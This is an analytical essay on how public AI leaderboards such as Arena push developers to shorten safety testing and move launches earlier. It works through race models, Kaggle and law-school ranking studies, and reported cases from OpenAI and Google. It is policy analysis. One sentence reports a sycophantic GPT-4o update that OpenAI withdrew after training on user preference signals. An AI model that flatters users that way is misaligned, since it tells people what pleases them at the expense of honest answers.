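The first term is the time in first place the developer gets by releasing today, and the second is the change from waiting. Waiting lengthens that time only if r exceeds f. With a lead of 7 points and an f of 0.1 points per day, an immediate release gives the developer 70 days in first place. A week of retuning that adds 2 points raises this to 83 days, while a week of tests that adds no points lowers it to 63.

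Safety work is usually like the second week. Checking whether a model helps people build weapons doesn't make voters like its answers more, so r is zero and each day of checking means one less day in first place, however fast or slowly rivals improve. If the checks lead to safeguards that make the model refuse more requests, r could be negative.

The same arithmetic can delay a launch. A developer that is 7 points behind, with an r of 0.5 and an f of 0.1, has to wait about 18 days before it can take first place.

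### A rival with a launch date

In practice, rivals' scores jump when somebody launches a model rather than rising smoothly. Suppose a developer has a model that would score 1520, enough for first place today, and knows that a rival will launch one that scores 1527 in three weeks. (These are the scores of Google's Argon and Carbon, assigned here to two imaginary companies.) If the developer releases now, it leads for 21 days, but if it tests for two weeks first, it leads for only seven. If it tests for four weeks and gains fewer than seven points, it can expect no time in first place.

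The rival's launch date creates a rush because much of the reward comes from reaching first place rather than holding it. With no rival due, the developer can test for four weeks and still get its headline, but with a rival due in three weeks, it has to launch first or go without. If only days in first place mattered, the rival's launch would make testing easier to justify. Four weeks of testing would lose the developer 28 days in first place if no rival were coming, but only 21 here, because the rival would take first place after three weeks anyway. The pressure falls mainly on developers that could be ready in three weeks only by cutting something, since those that couldn't possibly be ready by then have no such reason to hurry.

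Usually nobody outside a rival company knows when it will launch its next model. If rival launches came at random, 63 days apart on average (the average lead in the year to November 2026), and each one beat the developer's model, then delaying release by four weeks for testing would cut the developer's expected time in first place from 63 days to 40. The developer would have a 64% chance of leading at all. If launches came every 35 days on average, which is the average lead that Smith reports, the same delay would cut the expected time from 35 days to 16 and the chance of leading would be 45%.

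### What the arithmetic leaves out

A day's delay also costs a day of sales, with or without a leaderboard. For a company with millions of paying customers, the ranking may add little to that pressure.

A developer that releases early also risks launching a faulty model. Suppose four weeks of testing would lower the chance of an embarrassing withdrawal from 3% to 1%. A developer that thought only of its own interests would do the tests if a withdrawal would hurt it more than 50 times as much as losing the lead. A serious failure would probably do that much damage, but a minor one probably wouldn't. The developer would consider harm to other people only as far as customers, courts or its own conscience made it do so.

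Other staff can also retune the model while safety tests run, in which case the delay does raise its score. A company already in first place gains little by replacing its own top model, as Google did when Carbon overtook Argon.

The most important omission is probably that rivals react to each other. If the company with the 1527 model learns that a competitor is about to launch, it may bring its own launch forward, which gives the competitor a reason to launch even sooner.

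### How fast the top score rises

The top score on Arena's text board rose from about 1501 in November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, to 1527 a year later, an average gain of about half a point a week.

The two scores aren't strictly on the same scale, because Arena has since refitted its scores and changed its corrections. Comparing two models on the same list avoids this problem. Claude Opus 4.6, which had taken first place in February, scored 1503 on IT之家's list for 16–22 November 2026, 24 points below Carbon. The two models reached first place about nine months apart, which gives an f of 0.09 points a day. Allowing for both scores' margins of error, f could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.13.

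The record score rose by about 8 points in ten months and then by 16 in less than a week. According to 杨, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1509 points on 27 September, Argon entered with 1525 four days later, and Carbon reached 1528 after that.

The score to beat can fall between launches. Argon had dropped to 1522 in IT之家's mid-November list and to 1520 a week later. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a chart that tracks each developer's best model daily, presents such declines as signs that developers degrade their models after launch. But a first score that was high by luck would show a similar decline as new votes arrived.

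The table uses rises in the top score over four periods. The last two columns assume that the score rises smoothly.

| Board and period | Rise in top score | f, in points a day | Points a week's work must add for waiting to pay | How long a 7-point lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, November 2025 to 27 September 2026 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 9 months |
| Text, November 2025 to November 2026 | 26 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 14 weeks |
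| Text, August to November 2026 | 18 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 6 weeks |
| Web development, August to November 2026 | 119 | 1.06 | 7.4 | 1 week |

The text board's slow growth gives a developer a reason to keep retuning a model before release. Suppose retuning could add up to 10 points and every two weeks of work captured half of the remaining gain, so 5 points in the first two weeks and 2.5 in the next two. To lead for as long as possible, the developer should stop when another day's work adds less than f, the board's daily growth. That happens after about 39 days at the text board's average pace for the year, or about 23 days at its pace since August. On the web development board, the developer should launch immediately, because even the first day of retuning would add less than f.

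Slow growth protects safety testing less well, because each day of testing still takes away a day in first place, although the developer loses a smaller share of its lead. Two weeks of tests use up a seventh of a 14-week lead and about a third of a six-week one. On the web development board, the lead would be gone before the tests were finished.

Slow growth does not by itself make first place change hands less often. The number of changes in a year is the year's rise in the top score divided by the average margin by which each new leader beats the old record. In the year to November 2026, the top score rose 26 points over five changes, or about five points each. Without Argon's jump, the other four averaged only 2.5. If developers launch with smaller leads, first place can change just as often when the top score barely rises. Slow growth therefore gives a developer more time to polish a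 model, but a rival also needs only a few points to take first place.

### What rivals do when they know each other's strength

The arithmetic above treats rivals' plans as fixed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to study what happens when they aren't. They had in mind a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, not a leaderboard, but they asked how a team's knowledge of its rivals affects the care it takes. They assume that:

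- Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, which they call enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

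A large μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the second by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it does better by undercutting when s > Δ/e. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e, the highest level at which the second team has no reason to undercut it. With an enmity of e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% when the gap is 0.5 and 90% when the gap is 0.1.

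If each team knows only its own capability, x, it can't respond to a particular rival. It chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is lower, so weak teams take the most risk. If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
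|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is the safest state in every row. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous, because a single close rival is enough to make the leader cut safety. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner is rarer, because it has to be weak and still beat everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues note an exception, shown in the fourth row. When enmity is low and capability counts for little, public knowledge can be safer than teams knowing only their own capability.

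Public knowledge is riskier with more competitors, because the expected gap between the top two is smaller. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 23% to 45%.

### When knowing is safer

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They consider two states developing a dangerous technology, with each state's performance again equal to its capability minus its safety. The chance that A wins is:

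P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × A's lead in performance))

This is the same kind of curve that Arena fits to its battles. The number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. If m is very large, any lead wins, as in the earlier model.

Public knowledge now has two opposite effects. Some rivals discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, because cutting safety then adds little to the chance of winning. For capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge when m was above 6 and safer when it was below. For the same capabilities and enmity, the formulas without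 luck give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is public or private.

They illustrate this with two historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, when the United States was close behind, and the Americans launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals didn't respond with programmes of their own. The cases were chosen to fit the theory, so they are more useful for explaining it than for testing it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile also avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

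A model with a 7-point lead wins only 51% of battles, so users barely prefer it to its rival. Once there are enough votes, however, that lead gives it sole possession of first place. An ordered list may therefore raise the risk more by making small leads decisive than by informing rivals. This effect is weaker when customers try both models before they buy.

The percentages in these theoretical models shouldn't be applied to Arena. Both describe a single race for an enormous prize, while companies can compete for first place on Arena again within weeks, and a company that comes second keeps most of its customers. Enmity, as the theory defines it, is therefore probably low. A leaderboard also shows the strength of AI models that are already public, whereas the teams in the theory learn about each other before the race is decided.

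A leaderboard is more dangerous than the races described by the basic models, in which only the winner's safety matters, because on Arena the losers release their AI models too. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined a version in which the loser's safety also counts and found that both sides took less care, because each side's caution disadvantaged only itself but benefited both.

### What contestants do when they can see the ranking

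The best measurements of how people respond to a public ranking come from Kaggle, a site where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied 57 Kaggle contests, which had an average of 894 teams and $30,489 in prizes. Because all the contests had live leaderboards, Lemus and Marshall estimated how skilled the teams were and how much effort each new entry took, then simulated the same contests without a leaderboard. The leaderboard raised the number of entries by 21% on average and the best score by 1.7%. Stronger teams made most of the extra entries. In about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard lowered the best score.

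They also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the simulation. They divided 220 students into 44 five-person contests with the same task, the same ten days and the same $50 prize, and showed a leaderboard in a randomly chosen half. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 entries on average, compared with about 8 for those without. The best score was also higher with a leaderboard, by 30% of the average.

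In the 57 large contests, teams that finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more after a rival took a clear lead, while the rest submitted about 4% less. Some of this difference may be circular, since a team that responds by working harder is more likely to finish in the top ten. But Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, found a similar split in 755 programming contests that assigned competitors at random. Most of the 2,775 contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. If AI developers behave the same way, a leaderboard puts the most pressure on the few companies near the top, which also tend to have the most capable models.

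Lemus and Marshall found no sign that teams timed their best entries, for example by holding back a breakthrough until just before the deadline so that strong rivals wouldn't have time to respond. Large jumps in the top score came evenly throughout the contests. One explanation they offer is that teams didn't know how good an entry was until Kaggle had scored it. An AI developer with a private Arena score knows roughly how good its model is before releasing it, so it has more opportunity to time the release.

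These Kaggle results apply only partly to AI model releases. A bad Kaggle entry harms nobody, so the contests show how a ranking affects effort and the number of attempts, but not whether people skip safety checks. A company that made more attempts with the same staff would have less time for each attempt, though it could hire more people.

Kaggle also bases its prizes on the final ranking, so a team wins nothing for leading in the second week. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) proposes prizes that depend on how a contest unfolds, to motivate players throughout. Arena already works more like this, because it has no final day and a developer gets publicity when it takes the lead. Developers therefore have a reason to release early that Kaggle's contestants don't have.

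Kaggle's deadline helps accuracy in one way, because the final ranking uses a hidden part of the test data that the live leaderboard doesn't use. The team at the top of the live leaderboard won only 29 of the 57 contests, although live and final scores were almost perfectly correlated.

### How ranked institutions change

Companies and universities may respond to a ranking more slowly and thoroughly than contestants do in an afternoon. Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, interviewed people at American law schools about the yearly rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools had moved money towards whatever counted in the ranking, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores, and had redefined some jobs around it. Some had also manipulated their figures, for example by moving students with weaker scores into part-time programmes that the formula left out.

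Espeland and Sauder call this reactivity, meaning that people change their behaviour because they are being measured. They describe two causes. The first is that a ranking puts very different schools on one scale, which makes small differences look important. The second is that people then act on those differences until they become real. Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, found evidence of the second in admissions. They concluded that the rankings magnified small and statistically random distinctions between schools and so helped create the differences they appeared to record.

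Law schools' experience with rankings is better evidence of how rankings affect what an organisation works on than of how they affect its speed, because a law school can't admit a class early to beat a rival. An AI developer that follows the same pattern will move staff from work that doesn't affect its leaderboard position to work that does. That leaves fewer people to do safety tests in the time available, even if no launch date changes.

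### Would rivals know anyway?

A sceptic could object that AI companies don't need a leaderboard to keep track of each other. Any developer can buy access to a rival's public model on the day of its release and test it as thoroughly as it likes, or read other people's tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared on 28 October, when only selected users had the model. It put Carbon first on four of the nine tests in its index and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on a separate coding index. Anthropic could learn more about where it was still ahead from those results than from a rank on Arena, and Carbon wasn't on Arena's text board yet.

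The objection is largely right about what rivals know. It is weaker as a defence of public rankings in general, because Artificial Analysis's index is also a public ranking. Arena may also give rivals a hint about launch dates that they would otherwise lack. Anyone who read TestingCatalog's report on the two code-named Google models could guess that a launch was near.

A public ranking creates pressure mainly through the reactions of customers, journalists and investors, rather than through what rivals learn from it. Suppose two developers knew from their own tests that one was 7 points ahead, and nobody else did. The leader could hardly advertise such a small difference, and customers wouldn't notice it, so neither company would have much reason to hurry. When a public ranking shows the same difference, people outside the companies react to it, and that makes a gain of a few points worth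 launching a model for.

Developers might not be calmer without a public ranking. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to their 40. By 1965 the United States had built more than a thousand. An AI company that had to guess at its rivals' progress could make the same mistake and rush to catch up with a competitor that was actually behind.

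## Release dates that moved and testing that was cut short

Showing that a ranking moved a release date requires evidence that the developer had planned a different date, that it changed the plan after a rival's rank appeared, and that someone who knew about the decision gave the rank as the reason. The stated reason matters because a strong rival model also brings new features, lower prices and press coverage, any of which could make a company hurry.

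Outsiders mostly learn about launch plans from employees who talk to reporters anonymously. These employees may know exactly what happened, or only what their own team believes. Executives who speak on the record usually know more, but they have good reason to deny that a launch was rushed.

### Google and OpenAI in late 2024

Google and OpenAI's exchange of first place on Arena in November 2024 continued into December.

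| Date | Model | Arena score | Rank at launch | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Google's Gemini-Exp-1114 | 1344 | Joint first | Developers, on a Google test site |
| 20 November | OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o (20241120) | 1361 | First | All ChatGPT users, and developers through the API |
| 21 November | Google's Gemini-Exp-1121 | 20 points above Gemini-Exp-1114 | Joint first | Developers, on the test site and through the API |
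| 6 December | Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 | – | First | Developers, on the test site and through the API |

Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model* reported that Google's model had more than 6,000 votes when it tied with OpenAI's September version of GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that it fell to fourth place with style control on. OpenAI then took the lead by 17 points, enough to win about 52% of battles, and held first place alone for one day.

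OpenAI can't have built its model in response to Google's. Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024) reports that the model had competed in battles for the previous week as "anonymous-chatbot" and collected more than 8,000 votes. It must therefore have entered Arena around 13 November, at about the time Google's model was released. OpenAI could still have chosen the launch day after seeing Google's rank, and it probably knew from its private results that its model would win.

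Something similar had happened on 14 August, when OpenAI took first place back from an experimental Gemini, also by 17 points and after a week of battles as "anonymous-chatbot". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) points out that Google had mentioned its Arena lead in a keynote the day before. But the test had begun about a week before the keynote, so OpenAI was already preparing a release.

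Google's release on 21 November looks more deliberate because it came one day after OpenAI's launch, but it would not be a very unlikely coincidence. If Google had already planned to release its second model on some working day in the two weeks after the first, the chance that it would land on the day after OpenAI's launch was about one in ten.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced the December release as marking one year since the first Gemini models, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024). The anniversary is a simpler explanation for the date than pressure from Arena, because it gave Google a reason to release that day whichever model led the leaderboard.

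The order of events fits a response to a ranking, but the other two pieces of evidence are missing. In *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121*, Willison (2024) described the exchange on the day it happened and reported no earlier plan. The Google announcement he quotes was about coding, reasoning and images, and OpenAI's was mainly about creative writing.

If the ranking influenced these dates, it probably moved them only by days. Google's models were experimental versions for developers, who expect faults. OpenAI's went straight to ChatGPT users around the world, so any skipped testing would have mattered more. Nobody has reported that OpenAI skipped any.

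### The code red memo

A year later, four developers released major models within two weeks. Arena added xAI's Grok 4.1 to its text leaderboard on 17 November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the 19th and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 26th.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, as 9to5Mac reported, six days before Google released Gemini 3. Arena took a week to list GPT-5.1, so these dates make it look as if OpenAI responded to Google in a day. Anyone who uses Arena's listing dates to look for reactions can easily get the order of two launches wrong.

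Gemini 3 Pro took first place. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told employees to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

The most detailed account of the memo is a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), which the newspaper Mint reprinted as *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Altman wrote that the top priority was to improve the company's models through "better use of user signals", and added as an example that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". People familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI paid close attention to Arena internally.

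The memo is strong evidence that the head of a leading developer wanted a high Arena rank, but the sentence is about how to improve the model, not when to release it. "User signals" are the choices people make when ChatGPT shows them two answers, which it does millions of times a day. Training on those choices makes a model better at winning the same kind of comparison on Arena.

OpenAI had seen this work with GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI tried it anonymously on Arena. Schechner and colleagues report that the model's success with users led engineers to keep relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. One of those updates was the sycophantic version that OpenAI withdrew in April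 2025. Arena therefore seems to have had some influence on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, even though the training feedback came from ChatGPT.

### Did OpenAI bring GPT-5.2 forward?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1. A few days before the launch, Tom Warren (2025) reported in The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release it later in December but had moved the target to 9 December because of pressure from competitors. Warren's sources described the model as OpenAI's first response to Gemini 3, which had "topped leaderboards".

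It is unclear how far OpenAI moved the release forward. The Independent's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after ‘code red’ declared* cites Warren's report but says the original plan was for "late December", which would mean a change of at least ten days or so. Warren wrote "later in December", which could mean anything from a few days to almost three weeks.

OpenAI had apparently settled on the earlier date by the time Altman declared the code red. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the memo promised a new reasoning model for the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. If Gemini 3 prompted the change, OpenAI decided on it within 13 days of Gemini 3's release.

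Schechner and colleagues report that some employees asked for a later release so that the company could make the model better, and that executives overruled them. The report doesn't mention a dropped safety test, and "better" may have meant faster or more accurate. This is still the best-documented case of a leading developer choosing an earlier date over objections from staff while a rival held first place on Arena.

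Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, denied that the code red had set the date. She told reporters at the launch that it had helped with the release, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 for many months.

To support this, the company said that customers including the legal AI startup Harvey, the note-taking app Notion, Box, Shopify and Zoom had been testing the model for "several weeks". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, observes that OpenAI must therefore have finished the model before the code red. If "several" means at least three, the customers had it by about 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 came out.

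Independent evidence supports the claim of long preparation. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-5.2* that GPT-5.2's training data ran to 31 August 2025, while GPT-5.1's stopped at 30 September 2024. Retuning GPT-5.1 for a week or two would probably not have added eleven months of knowledge.

Simo also said that the new model was better on almost every measure of safety, including its answers to people in mental distress, and that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. Weeks of customer testing do check whether a model works, but a legal startup is unlikely to test whether the model helps people make weapons.

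Simo's and Warren's accounts could both be true, because a model can take many months to build and still come out two weeks ahead of plan. The code red came 13 days after Gemini 3, so OpenAI could have moved the date because of Google before Altman wrote the memo. But Simo was a named executive who would have known the reason, and she was talking about that week, while Warren's sources were anonymous. On the other hand, OpenAI was trying to sell GPT-5.2 to businesses, which might hesitate to buy a rushed model.

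Competition seems more likely than not to have brought the launch forward by some days, since Warren reported a specific earlier plan and the separately reported dispute with staff fits that report. It is much less certain that a ranking had this effect.

### What else was worrying OpenAI

OpenAI was worried about competition before Gemini 3 took first place. In October 2025, executives declared a "code orange" and pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth, according to Schechner and colleagues. The Gemini app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store after Google released its nano-banana image model in August.

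Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, collected other figures that would have alarmed the company:

- Monthly users of the Gemini app rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in the third quarter. ChatGPT had more than 800 million a week.
- Visits to Gemini's website rose 14.3% in November, while ChatGPT's fell for the second time that year.
- Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated OpenAI's share of the business market at 27%, behind Anthropic's 40% and ahead of Google's 21%. OpenAI disputes these figures and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

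A company with these problems had reason to release a better model soon even without Arena. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, it would basically destroy OpenAI's business of selling models through its API. The researcher's concern was about quality and price, which customers can judge without a leaderboard.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.2 also suggests that it wasn't aiming for first place in text. Arena added the model to its web development board on launch day but not to the text board until 16 December, five days later. If OpenAI had wanted a text rank quickly, it would probably have arranged for enough votes before the launch, as it had with GPT-5 in August. By February, when the code red was due to end, OpenAI had no model in the top eight on the text board.

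OpenAI promoted the launch with benchmark results instead. It reported that GPT-5.2 met or beat human experts on 70.9% of the tasks in GDPval, its own test of professional work, compared with 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, more than 12 points above Gemini 3 Pro. Schechner and colleagues report that executives hoped for new momentum among coding and business customers, who care about such results. If a ranking did influence the release date, it is at least as likely to have been a benchmark table as Arena.

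Altman's wish to lead Arena may have had more to do with the next model. OpenAI planned to release it in January with better images, more speed and a better personality, and then end the code red. Personality and speed affect a person's choice between two chat answers more than they affect a score on a professional benchmark.

Competition also made OpenAI delay some releases, because it didn't have the staff and computing power to hurry everything at once. To concentrate on ChatGPT, Altman postponed advertising, shopping features and some work on agents, and proposed pausing side projects like the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

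### Counting releases in 2026

If rankings make developers hurry, releases might come more often or bunch together after one developer takes the lead. The table counts the text models from the five largest American developers that Arena added to its changelog in 2026. A model listed at several reasoning settings counts once.

| Month | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
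| January | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| February | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| March | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| April | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| May | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| June | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| July | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| August | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| September | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| October, to the 26th | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The total is 41 models in about ten months. Releasebot's copy of the changelog adds GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 for November. The true total is higher, because two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, had also reached the text board by late November.

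The pace had hardly changed from the year before. Between 1 August and 26 October, Arena added 14 text models from these developers in 2026, compared with 12 in 2025. Rankings may have kept the pace high in both years, but by this count they weren't speeding it up much.

September stands out, with nine models. Counting models listed together, such as the three versions of GPT-5.6, as one launch gives 36 launches, or 3.6 a month. If launches came independently and at random, the monthly totals would be at least this uneven more than a fifth of the time, so September could be a cluster of reactions or just a busy month.

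The last nine days of that month look the most like a race. Grok 4.7 joined its first Arena board on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on the 23rd, GPT-6 Luna on the 24th, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the 29th, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol on the 30th. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Sol on the web development board one week after GPT-6 Sol joined its first board.

But if the 36 launches were spread at random over roughly 210 working days, about three pairs would still fall on the same day. A changelog also contains no plans or motives, so even a very tight cluster of launches can't show that anyone changed a date.

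A more direct check is how quickly a rival followed when a new model took first place. Four of the 41 models took first place, and for each one the table shows the next text model that Arena listed from another of the five developers.

| New leader | Listed (2026) | Next rival model | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 June | Muse Spark 1.1 | 30 |
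| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 September | Gemini 4 Argon | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 |

The average wait was 12.5 days. If rivals had ignored the leader and launched at random at their usual rate, it would have been about 11.5 days, so there is no sign that a new leader made them release sooner. Four cases are too few to rule out an effect of a few days, and one of them is unusual because Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for most of June. Listing dates can also trail releases by weeks, although the lag is small for Anthropic's flagship models. Epoch AI dates the releases of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 to 5 February, 16 April and 9 June, each one day before Arena listed the model on its text board.

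The other 37 models never led the text board. Many were small, cheap versions that could not have been meant to. But in March, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 also entered the top ten below first place, in third, sixth and seventh, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026). Their developers evidently didn't delay their release until they could come first.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

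GPT-4o is the clearest case of a launch date that cut into the time for safety testing. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, Google I/O.

That July, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. They completed the tests in a week. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. One person told the newspaper that the company had basically failed at the process.

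The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o and worked 20-hour days, because executives wanted to present the model before Google's conference and draw attention away from the event. The Journal also reported that a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness.

OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners on safety, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The safety report it published in August rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade people as just inside the "medium" risk band, and the company's rules allowed it to release a model with that rating. So the hurried tests don't seem to have let through a model that OpenAI would otherwise have had to withhold. But the staff could not have known that beforehand, and they had little time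 to check their work.

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024 and that Altman moved the release up to 13 May after learning of Google's plans. OpenAI has denied liability.

The stated reason for GPT-4o's launch date was to get ahead of Google's conference. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo led Arena that spring, so the company did not need to regain first place. GPT-4o later set a record score there, which helped its publicity. OpenAI would still have had a motive to launch before Google's conference if nobody had ranked either company's models.

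A conference may create a stronger deadline than a leaderboard. Google announces the date of its conference months ahead and journalists plan to cover it, whereas companies seldom know exactly when a rival will take first place.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version on 25 March 2025, and it immediately took first place on Arena by about 40 points. Google published the model card, which reports a model's test results and known risks, on 16 April. People could therefore use the model for 22 days before they could read about its safety tests.

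In early April, Google told the news site TechCrunch that it hadn't published a model card because the release was experimental, and that it had already tested the model for safety, partly by having people try to make it misbehave. When the card appeared, some outside experts found it sparse. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises about openness it made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those promises and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

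The document's lateness doesn't prove that testing was late, because Google may have finished every test before 25 March and needed three more weeks to write up and approve the results. No one has reported that Google moved the release to get a rank. The case does show that Arena gave an experimental model a full ranking before its developer had published any safety results, and that Arena's listing rules gave Google no reason to publish them sooner.

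### From months to days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models for dangerous abilities. Testers sometimes had only days, compared with several months before, and some had less than a week to test o3. One person who had six months to test GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

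The newspaper's sources blamed competition and the wish to release new models quickly, not a particular leaderboard. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Automation can justify shorter testing in some cases, since a program can put thousands of standard questions to a model overnight, which might once have taken a team weeks. The justification is weaker for dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for, because the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that people need time to find those.

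The o3 release also shows that a long wait before launch doesn't guarantee long testing. OpenAI released the model almost four months after announcing it but kept changing it in the meantime. Testers who get the final version a few days before launch have only those days to find out what the last changes did.

By 2026, the gaps between releases were no longer long enough for six months of testing on each new version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out 70 days after Opus 4.6. Judging by the dates the models were first listed on Arena, Claude Fable 5.2 came 68 days after Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra came 74 days after GPT-6 Astra.

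These gaps between releases don't measure how long companies tested each version. A new version may share most of its training with the last one and need fewer new checks, and a company can start testing one version before it releases another. But a developer that wanted to give every version as much testing time as GPT-4 had would need to test two or three at once.

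## What weakens the pressure, and how leaderboards could be changed

### Models that developers held back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Anthropic wanted the people who defend important systems to have it first. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June it expanded the programme to about 200 organizations, 9to5Mac reported. Anthropic had said the week before that models this capable needed stronger safeguards against cyberattacks before a general release.

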